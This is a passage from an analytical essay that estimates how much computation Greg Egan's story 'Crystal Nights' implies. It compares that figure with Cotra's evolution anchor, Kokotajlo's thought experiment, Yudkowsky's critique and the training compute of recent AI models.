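Staged challenges helped in Avida, where populations often evolved a complex function when they were rewarded for simpler ones, but never without those rewards. Egan's famines are harsher and less informative, because a tribe that almost manages to plan its way to the new fruit starves just like one that never tries. Selection therefore can't favour near misses.

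### From theory of mind to language

About eighteen months after the project starts, the Phites show a basic theory of mind, meaning that they can distinguish what others know from what they know themselves. By the end of the second year, some species use simple tools, build crude shelters and grow domesticated plants, and Egan describes them as at least as intelligent as chimpanzees. Language emerges after some further months of famine. Once the Phites are talking about grief, among other things, Cliff decides to make them immortal, which ends their biological evolution.

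The rest of the story is about culture. Software called the Thought Police encourages useful ideas among the Phites and suppresses inconvenient ones. The Phites invent mathematics, improve their brains, build computers, and finally escape into a universe of their own, taking Cliff's crystals with them. Vector's *BSFA nominee*, a round-up of reviews, includes a complaint that the Thought Police are "too much like a hand-wave" after the concrete methods of selection earlier in the story. The complaint is fair and is a good reason to stop any estimate of the computation at the end of the second year.

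Commenters on the same article also disagreed about what the Phites are selected for. One assumed that they must begin as programs with a built-in score, gaining points for food and losing them for lack of shelter. Others replied that the Phites live and die by the physics of their world, as animals do, which fits Egan's description better. Egan never says what the first Phites were like, however. This matters because a simulation that started from a working crab would skip much of the evolutionary history that Cotra counts.

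### How much computation the story implies

Egan gives no total, so the following is a rough reconstruction and not a figure from the story. It multiplies the number of Phites by the speed of the simulation, the length of the project in seconds and the computation each brain performs:

10^7 Phites × 10^6 × (6 × 10^7 seconds) × (10^9 to 10^14 FLOP/s) = 6 × 10^29 to 6 × 10^34 FLOP.

That is about 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, or 6 to 11 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

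| Quantity | Cotra | "Crystal Nights" | Basis for the story's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at once | 10^21 | 10^7 | Text: Cliff erases ten million Phites and keeps a few thousand |
| Simulated seconds | 10^16 | 6 × 10^13 | Text: two years at a million times normal speed |
| FLOP/s per animal | 10^4 | 10^9 to 10^14 | Assumed: the brain of a crab or a chimpanzee |
| Total (FLOP) | 10^41 | 6 × 10^29 to 6 × 10^34 | |

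The figures from the text are rough. Ten million is the population at one moment, and it may have been different at other times. Egan mentions the speed only later, when he writes that with the crystal running at full speed, Phites can think "millions of times faster" than people. "Millions" suggests more than one million, but Crace slows the simulation whenever someone needs to watch it.

For the low end, *Brain architecture of the largest living land arthropod, the Giant Robber Crab* puts the number of neurons that process smells at about 500,000 on each side of the brain. At Shulman and Bostrom's 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, a million neurons come to 10^9 FLOP/s. This leaves out the rest of the crab's brain, but robber crabs are also unusually large. For the high end, Carlsmith judged in his work for Open Philanthropy that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain.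 A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person, so the high end is 10^14 FLOP/s, rounded down to a power of ten.

The brains would start at the size of a crab's and have to grow, so neither the low nor the high estimate describes the whole project. If the computation per brain grew at a constant percentage rate from 10^9 to 10^14 FLOP/s, the total would be about 5 × 10^33 FLOP. Most of it would be used in the last few months, when the brains are largest. At two dollars an hour for an H100, the total would cost roughly 3 × 10^15 dollars in 2026, or about 25 years of world output. The low estimate would cost about 350 billion dollars.

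Nearly all of the reduction in computation comes from the smaller population. Cliff has 14 orders of magnitude fewer animals than Cotra, but his animals' larger brains offset 5 to 10 of those orders. Such a small population is plausible if progress doesn't depend on extremely rare mutations.

The short history is harder to believe. Two years at a million times normal speed is only two million years, while the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived about 560 million years ago. If Phites had one generation a year and gained one useful bit in each, they would gain two million bits, a fortieth of Baum's figure. Copying anatomy or shortening lives could raise the rate. Cliff's methods have to save time as well as computation, because re-enacting 600 million years at that speed would take 600 years.

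The estimate also leaves out rain, plants, prey and the rest of Sapphire. Brains on Sapphire are made of beads, like everything else alive there, so the crystal simulates thought by simulating beads. If updating a bead takes about as much computation as updating a simple neuron, the total depends on how many beads are in brains and how many are in everything else. A planet's worth of plants could easily need more computation than ten million crab brains, but it would matter much less next to ten million chimpanzee brains.

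No known physics would allow a single sequential processor to run the crystal's simulation. Even with crab brains, the crystal has to perform 10^22 FLOP/s, which leaves a sequential processor 10^-22 seconds for each operation. Light travels 3 × 10^-14 metres in that time, thousands of times less than the distance between neighbouring atoms. If a signal had to cross one atomic spacing per step, the processor could perform only about 10^18 steps a second. A parallel machine could avoid this limit by simulating many Phites at once, but it would still produce heat. At 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP and Landauer's minimum energy for each, the crystal, which is smaller than a tablespoon, would give off about 29 kilowatts with crab brains and 2.9 gigawatts with chimpanzee brains. Only a computer that avoided erasing information could produce less heat.

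### Dehghani's maze

Dehghani turns the job down. Her technical objection is that AI research is like a maze, where "there's nowhere that speed alone can take us". She already has access to a large academic computing network, but a lack of insight holds her back. This resembles the view in McCarthy's files that the ideas of 1976 might fail even on machines a billion times more powerful.

Cliff replies that he wrote a program for solving mazes when he was twelve. Dehghani says it probably worked on small ones, but she could design a maze in half a day that would defeat it even on the crystal. Her point is that the difficulty can grow exponentially with the depth of the maze. If each junction has two branches and nothing shows which one is right, a machine a trillion times faster can search only 40 junctions deeper, because 2^40 is about a trillion.

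Cliff agrees, and says he wants to hire her because any strategy she devised would be far better than a blind search. He points out that evolution produced the only conscious minds we know of, and proposes to speed it up with more refined selection and better-targeted variation.

I think this answers her objection only if the maze contains clues, like the useful intermediate designs that guided evolution. If such clues lead all the way to human intelligence, the crystal's speed is valuable. If our ancestors got past some junction by luck, Cliff may have to search that part of the maze by brute force, which is roughly what happens in the famines. Egan lets him succeed, but an author can choose how hard the search is.

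In her own research, Dehghani instead has robots play with coloured blocks alongside human infants and learn languages from adult volunteers by imitating baby talk. In Cotra's terms, this is much closer to the lifetime anchor than to the evolution anchor. This approach avoids evolution's computation only if the robots start with a design that can learn as a child does. Researchers would have to find that design by thinking or by a smaller search, and Dehghani says she would rather spend a thousand years getting it right.

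She also objects that evolving minds would inflict enormous suffering. Cliff defends the culls by saying he can't afford a half-billion-dollar crystal for every side branch. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, Egan wrote that anyone who evolved intelligent life in this way would be "utterly morally bankrupt".

### Kokotajlo's million-fold saving

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) turned the idea into a thought experiment about forecasting. He imagined a fairy making every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that used 10^23 FLOP in our world, such as AlphaStar, could then use 10^35. He asked what people could build by the end of 2020.

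One of Kokotajlo's five answers is a project called Crystal Nights, and he writes that "the name comes from an excellent short story". He links to it and later describes its plot in the comments, where other readers discuss the Phites, so there is no doubt which story he means. The project would fill a planet-sized virtual world with primitive creatures of many different designs and let them evolve, for a billion simulated years if necessary. Kokotajlo takes Cotra's 10^41 FLOP as the requirement, which leaves his budget a million times too small. He thinks the designers could make up the difference:

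- They could start with large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually. Kokotajlo guesses that this might save one or two orders of magnitude but says the amount is unclear.
- They could give the creatures "magic traits", such as coming back to life several times or passing parts of a trained brain to their offspring. Large brains would need little food, and no skull would limit their size.
- They could stop wasteful contests, such as the one for larger antlers, raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species gets stuck.
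- They could fill the world with monoliths that dispense food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles, and perhaps teach them English.

Kokotajlo adds that a team of experts would surely think of more savings. Passing on parts of a trained brain is close to what Phite parents do, and it may save the most, because the young wouldn't have to relearn everything. The other savings are hard to judge. Kokotajlo compares the puzzles with dog breeding, which changed wolves much faster than nature does. But breeders mostly worked with variation that wolves already had, and they changed size, coat and temperament far more than general intelligence. A monolith would also feed any creature that found a trick for passing its test.

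Starting with large brains could raise the total, since each such animal takes at least 100,000 times as much computation as a nematode. It saves computation only if the population shrinks by a larger factor, as it does in the story. Kokotajlo doesn't give a population. His budget is close to the 6 × 10^34 FLOP at the top of the reconstruction above, but only by coincidence, because he took it from AlphaStar and the fairy's gift.

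A footnote also gives Shulman and Bostrom's range as 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP. The lower figure includes the thousandfold error in their paper. If the baseline is their total for simple neurons, 3 × 10^44 FLOP, the designers would have to reduce the computation by nine and a half orders of magnitude instead of six.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of transformative AI in the fairy's world at 90%, compared with Carlsmith's 65% and the roughly 50% implied by Cotra's forecast. The 90% covers all five projects together, including a giant game-playing network and a language model far larger than GPT-3, so we can't infer from it how likely the evolutionary project, Crystal Nights, is to succeed. Kokotajlo included Crystal Nights for people who suspect that neural networks lack some essential ingredient, which evolution might find.

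Several readers objected. One, who works in aerospace, doubted that anyone could build good enough virtual worlds, since engineers often lack the data to simulate even fuel sloshing in a weightless tank. Kokotajlo replied that the physics needn't be accurate, only complex in the right ways. He pointed out that the designers in Egan's story chose physics that was easier to compute and more likely to produce intelligence. This answers the demand for realism, but nobody knows which kinds of complexity are needed.

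Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally that people don't usually design things much better than evolution does, that evolution needed a lot of computation to produce the brain, and that reproducing it with current technology might therefore need more than twelve extra orders of magnitude of computation. He was arguing mainly against another of the five projects, a search for a working simulated brain. He calculated that a similar search for a worm's 302 neurons would take only 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about three dollars of computation, yet he knew of no one who had simulated a worm convincingly. Kokotajlo answered that small brains may be harder to imitate per neuron, because genes can specify each neuron's role more exactly. Shah's example is also a useful warning for evolutionary projects, because even a search that needs little computation can fail if its designers have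 left out something that matters.

Energy was another concern. One reader calculated that 10^35 FLOP would take about 2.8 times the world's 2022 electricity generation, assuming Landauer's minimum and a million bit erasures per FLOP. At the efficiency of an H100, it would take nearly 700 times that year's generation. Kokotajlo had already said that the speed-up was magic, so the energy requirement doesn't undermine his thought experiment about what would happen if the computation were available, but it is a serious objection to assuming that people could soon do that much computation.

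Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret (2021), in *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, complained that Kokotajlo never defended the idea that 10^35 FLOP would soon be available. Kokotajlo answered that he didn't expect it to be. He meant that anyone who becomes confident that 10^35 FLOP is enough should also think it more likely that smaller amounts are enough. Shimi wasn't persuaded. He replied by analogy that learning something can be done for 10^12 dollars doesn't suggest that it can be done for 10^6 dollars.

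For Crystal Nights, Kokotajlo largely conceded the point, writing that his figures are probably evidence that a version with only six extra orders of magnitude, or 10^29 FLOP, would *not* work. That much computation would cost about $56 billion to rent in 2026, but it is only a sixth of what the story's project would need even if the brains never grew beyond a crab's.

Time could be a problem even with enough computation. Under Sempere's post, the commenter who had proposed a computer for every ten-metre square guessed that shortcuts like Kokotajlo's might save six orders of magnitude. When pressed, the commenter accepted that signal delays between processors could make the run take at least dozens of years. Egan avoids such delays by putting all of Sapphire on one crystal.

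## What the training of AI models has shown

Nobody has tried to evolve minds on the scale of Cliff's project. AI companies have instead trained larger and larger neural networks by gradient descent. Their results show what a different method has achieved with a roughly known amount of computation.

### Fourteen orders of magnitude

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably took more. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 calculations.

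A figure of 10^27 FLOP for training OpenAI's Astra is plausible. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics chips. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the run uses 40% of that capacity, 100,000 chips would perform 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months.

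| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 14.8 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | almost 10^27 | 14.0 |

Most of these numbers are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch AI labels the one for Claude Opus 4 speculative. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) complains that companies know their training compute but don't publish it. She writes that Epoch has hardly any estimates for the leading models of the past year, and that its estimates can be off by a factor of 30. An error that large would change the gap by about one and a half orders of magnitude.

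The table also covers only final training runs. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more on GPT-5 when experiments are included. Epoch projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would buy at most 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, almost thirteen orders of magnitude less than Cotra's 10^41. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and would need about two trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

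Models trained with this much computation can do many difficult tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and the model has helped to solve open problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for years. It also writes and tests software, finds ways to exploit security flaws, analyses scientific data, and operates ordinary programs through the screen as a person would, for example to fill in a tax form.

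*Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This threshold differs from Cotra's transformative AI, which no model has reached yet.

Astra makes Cotra's comparison between AlphaStar and evolution much more striking. By her figures, the world's animals perform 10^27 FLOP in a hundred seconds. Astra also works in dozens of fields, while AlphaStar played a single game.

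### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that nobody can predict the arrival of AI from such comparisons. The essay, an invented dialogue, opens with a forecast Moravec made in 1988. Moravec estimated that the human brain performs 10^13 operations per second, expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and predicted human-level AI for the same date. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

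According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes given that knowledge. He thought Moravec had a good graph of the first but almost no information about the other two. Cotra added the computation needed for training, which Moravec had left out, but Yudkowsky thought she was guessing about the same unknowns.

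Yudkowsky's best example was energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. They presumably use computation in different ways too, and comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand it less. As he put it, "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock." He thought the evolution anchor had the same problem, since worms eating each other and researchers testing ideas are such different ways to design a mind.

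Yudkowsky was confident that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can perform only about a hundred sequential steps during a quick act of perception, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking turns, but the reverse isn't always possible. This is a reason to expect that efficient minds are possible, but it is little help in estimating how much computation it takes to find one, which is what the evolution anchor is for.

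Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrated the objection in his 2022 review with a Victorian scientist who wants to forecast space travel. The scientist reasons that the Moon travels through space, extends the trend in ship size until ships are as big as the Moon, and predicts space travel in 2052. The scientist is wrong to measure size, because space travel depends on inventing the rocket.

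### Replies to the objection

Karnofsky replied to the point about watts that he would forecast AI from power consumption if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines had started to show insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect. He thought computation had roughly this relationship to AI performance.

That is a good defence of Cotra's neural network anchors, because researchers have measured how networks improve with training compute. It is a much weaker defence of the evolution anchor. Nobody has measured how intelligence increased with the computation done by natural selection, and in experiments that compare selection with gradient descent, the ratio of the compute they need varies greatly between tasks.

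Other replies concerned the history of computing. Shulman argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress. Christiano said that modern chess software would have let someone win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made the same win more than 1,000 times cheaper. But he added that the old programs could hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware, so by that measure software matters far more.

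Mark Xu reconciled the two results by suggesting that each algorithm improves with computation only up to a point, after which researchers have to find a new algorithm that can use more. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, noted that this could justify treating biological figures as upper bounds. If researchers always find a good algorithm soon after they have enough computation to run it, they will match biology with the same amount of computation if biology uses the best possible algorithm, and with less if it uses a worse one.

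Kosoy was suspicious of the assumption that performance would keep rising smoothly across very different algorithms. Even if it does, her argument supports 10^41 only as an upper bound. None of these replies resolves Yudkowsky's objection to using the figure as a *best guess*, and Alexander also thought it was useful only as an extreme upper bound.

Yudkowsky placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and that of a childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as possible from experience. He predicted that new methods would move AI towards the childhood end, so it should arrive earlier than Cotra's median of around 2050. Cotra's figures for the two ends are 10^41 and 10^24 FLOP, and Astra's training computation is three orders of magnitude above the lower one.

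### How Cotra's forecast turned out

Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten in early 2026, when a median around 2050 no longer seemed plausible to him. He drew on John Crox's 2025 report card, in which Crox checked Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model against data and projections from Epoch.

The main measure is effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how much useful training each operation does. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Physical computation alone grew by a factor of 3.6, which happens to equal their forecast for effective compute. Better algorithms contributed another factor of 3, compared with the 1.3 they had forecast.

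Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Over five years, the total error compounds to a factor of about 230. It may be larger, since Epoch AI now estimates that physical training compute has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet. Using the study's rate unchanged would have removed only about a third of the error in her estimate. Alexander blames the rest on the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was already easy and most of the simple improvements had been made, while many remained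 for the hardest tasks.

So the forecast failed on one of the two quantities that Yudkowsky had said Moravec couldn't extrapolate. Yudkowsky was also right that Cotra's dates were too late. But he had expected a new kind of AI to make her calculations obsolete, and Alexander doesn't think that happened. Deep learning continued to improve with scale, much as Cotra had assumed, but faster than she had expected.

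Computation alone doesn't explain the improvement in AI models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra's original forecast had given only about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though in 2022 she had already moved her median to the earlier date of 2040. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) refers to "an apparent acceleration" in progress that was already very fast. In early 2026, Alexander described current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expect deep learning to fail.

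None of these revisions depends much on the evolution anchor. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if one deletes every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

Alexander also used the length of tasks to judge the anchors. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete, and by early 2026 this had reached hours, approaching a day. He concluded that a horizon of seconds was too short for AGI and one of years was probably unnecessary. This is suggestive, but Cotra's effective horizon measures how long a model must act during *training* before anyone can tell whether it did well, and a model might learn from short exercises and still manage long projects.

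### The evidence against 10^41 as a best guess

Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison must adjust for later progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for six years, they improved by a factor of about 700. Astra's 10^27 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor and between Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

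Growth of 10.7 times a year probably can't last the eleven years it would take to cover those eleven orders of magnitude, because it depends partly on rising spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has been rising 3.5 times a year. At two dollars an hour for an H100, Astra's computation would cost more than half a billion dollars even if the chips were used with perfect efficiency. If spending kept rising at the same rate, a single run would cost 1% of American output in about five years. Algorithms would reach Cotra's limit of five orders of magnitude at around the same time. About six orders would then remain, and they would have to come from better chips. At the recent 49% annual improvement in what a dollar buys, that would take more than thirty years, if chips can improve that much at all.

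The closer today's models are to transformative AI, the more the record counts against the best guess. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a spread of about five orders of magnitude on either side of its median. If we ignore the skew, a bell curve that wide implies only about a 1% chance that the requirement is as low as 7 × 10^29 FLOP. If models like Astra transform the world, the evolution anchor will have been a very poor guide to the computation required, and the lower anchors will have been far better.

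If they don't, the requirement could still be several orders of magnitude higher. A sceptic could say that the last part of the task is the hard part, as it may have been in evolution. But the anchor also assumes that human methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and today's models are already hard to reconcile with that, because an equally efficient method should not get from random numbers to research mathematics in the equivalent of a hundred seconds of animal life.

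The training record is consistent with 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit on the computation needed for AGI, but it could hardly have contradicted that limit. To refute it, someone would have to train a model with more than 10^41 FLOP and still not get AGI, and nobody can train a model that large. If we accept OpenAI's description of Astra, the limit is correct but no longer useful, because 10^27 FLOP is a much lower one.

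That lower ceiling applies only to developers who have the internet to train on. The worms in Cotra's estimate had nothing to read.

### Human text as inherited computation

A network starts training with random parameters, so in one sense it starts from nothing. But its training data consists largely of books, articles, conversations and computer code, and people, whose minds evolved, wrote nearly all of it. Alexander's first review in Astral Codex Ten argues that a child's training data includes, in a sense, everything its ancestors experienced, because the structure of the child's brain already contains assumptions about the world. One could similarly argue that an AI model benefits from evolution through its training data.

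The case for this view is strong. To predict what people write, a network has to learn much of what people know, including how objects behave, what people want and how one step of a plan leads to the next. The text already uses these ideas, so training doesn't have to find out which ideas are useful, whereas natural selection had to find brains that could form such ideas.

The amount of training text supports the same conclusion. A child learns to speak fluently from about 10^8 words, while a large model may train on 2 × 10^13 word fragments, about 200,000 times as many. A natural explanation is that evolution gave children a very good starting point, and that models compensate for lacking one by training on far more text.

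We can also estimate how much computation went into the text. The figures below use Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP over 32 years.

| Computation behind the text | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Writing 2 × 10^13 word fragments at one second each | 2 × 10^28 |
| 32 years of brain activity for each of a billion writers | 10^33 |
| The same for the roughly 10^11 people ever born | 10^35 |
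| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Even the compute in the first row is twenty times Astra's training compute. If we also count the compute in the last row, Astra took slightly more than 10^41 FLOP, and the difference of fourteen orders of magnitude disappears.

But this accounting treats the computation needed to produce information as a measure of its value to whoever uses it. A multiplication table saves a pupil the same work whether a teacher wrote it in ten minutes or a supercomputer spent a year on it. Most of the 10^41 FLOP took place in worms whose lives left no trace in any book. Text also doesn't contain the design that evolution eventually found. Baum's 80 million bits for the program in human DNA would fit in a ten-megabyte file, but nobody knows how to write out the part that makes a brain learn, so AI researchers had to invent their own learning method.

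The accounting would also apply to chess programs, pocket calculators and the engineers who build them, because all are products of evolved minds. If each of them inherits 10^41 FLOP, no machine could ever count as evidence that engineers are more efficient than evolution. Cotra was asking how much computation a project would have to pay for, and developers don't have to pay for computation that evolution has already done.

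Some of what models can do also goes beyond the text they were trained on. A model can't copy the proof of an open problem from text that doesn't contain it. Developers train models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned to play Go and chess better than any person without studying any human games. But reinforcement learning usually starts from a network already trained on an enormous amount of text, as do the evolution strategies that fine-tune language models. And AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games and a clear result at the end of each one.

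The case against counting human-written text is much stronger than the case for it when forecasting AI, because the text already exists and anyone building AGI can use it. But the case for counting it is serious when estimating what it would take to evolve intelligence again from simple nervous systems. Such a project couldn't start with human writing, and an animal as simple as a worm couldn't use it anyway. The text might be reducing the computation developers need by one order of magnitude or by all fourteen, and we can't determine which from today's training runs.

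Developers could narrow this down by training agents from random parameters in a rich simulated world, with no human text, pictures or demonstrations, and comparing them with language models that used the same amount of computation. No published training run of this kind has used close to 10^27 FLOP. If the agents learned to plan and communicate, that would suggest that human text is useful but not essential for developing these abilities. If they never got past the abilities of an insect, that would suggest that language models get from human text much of what evolution had to produce.
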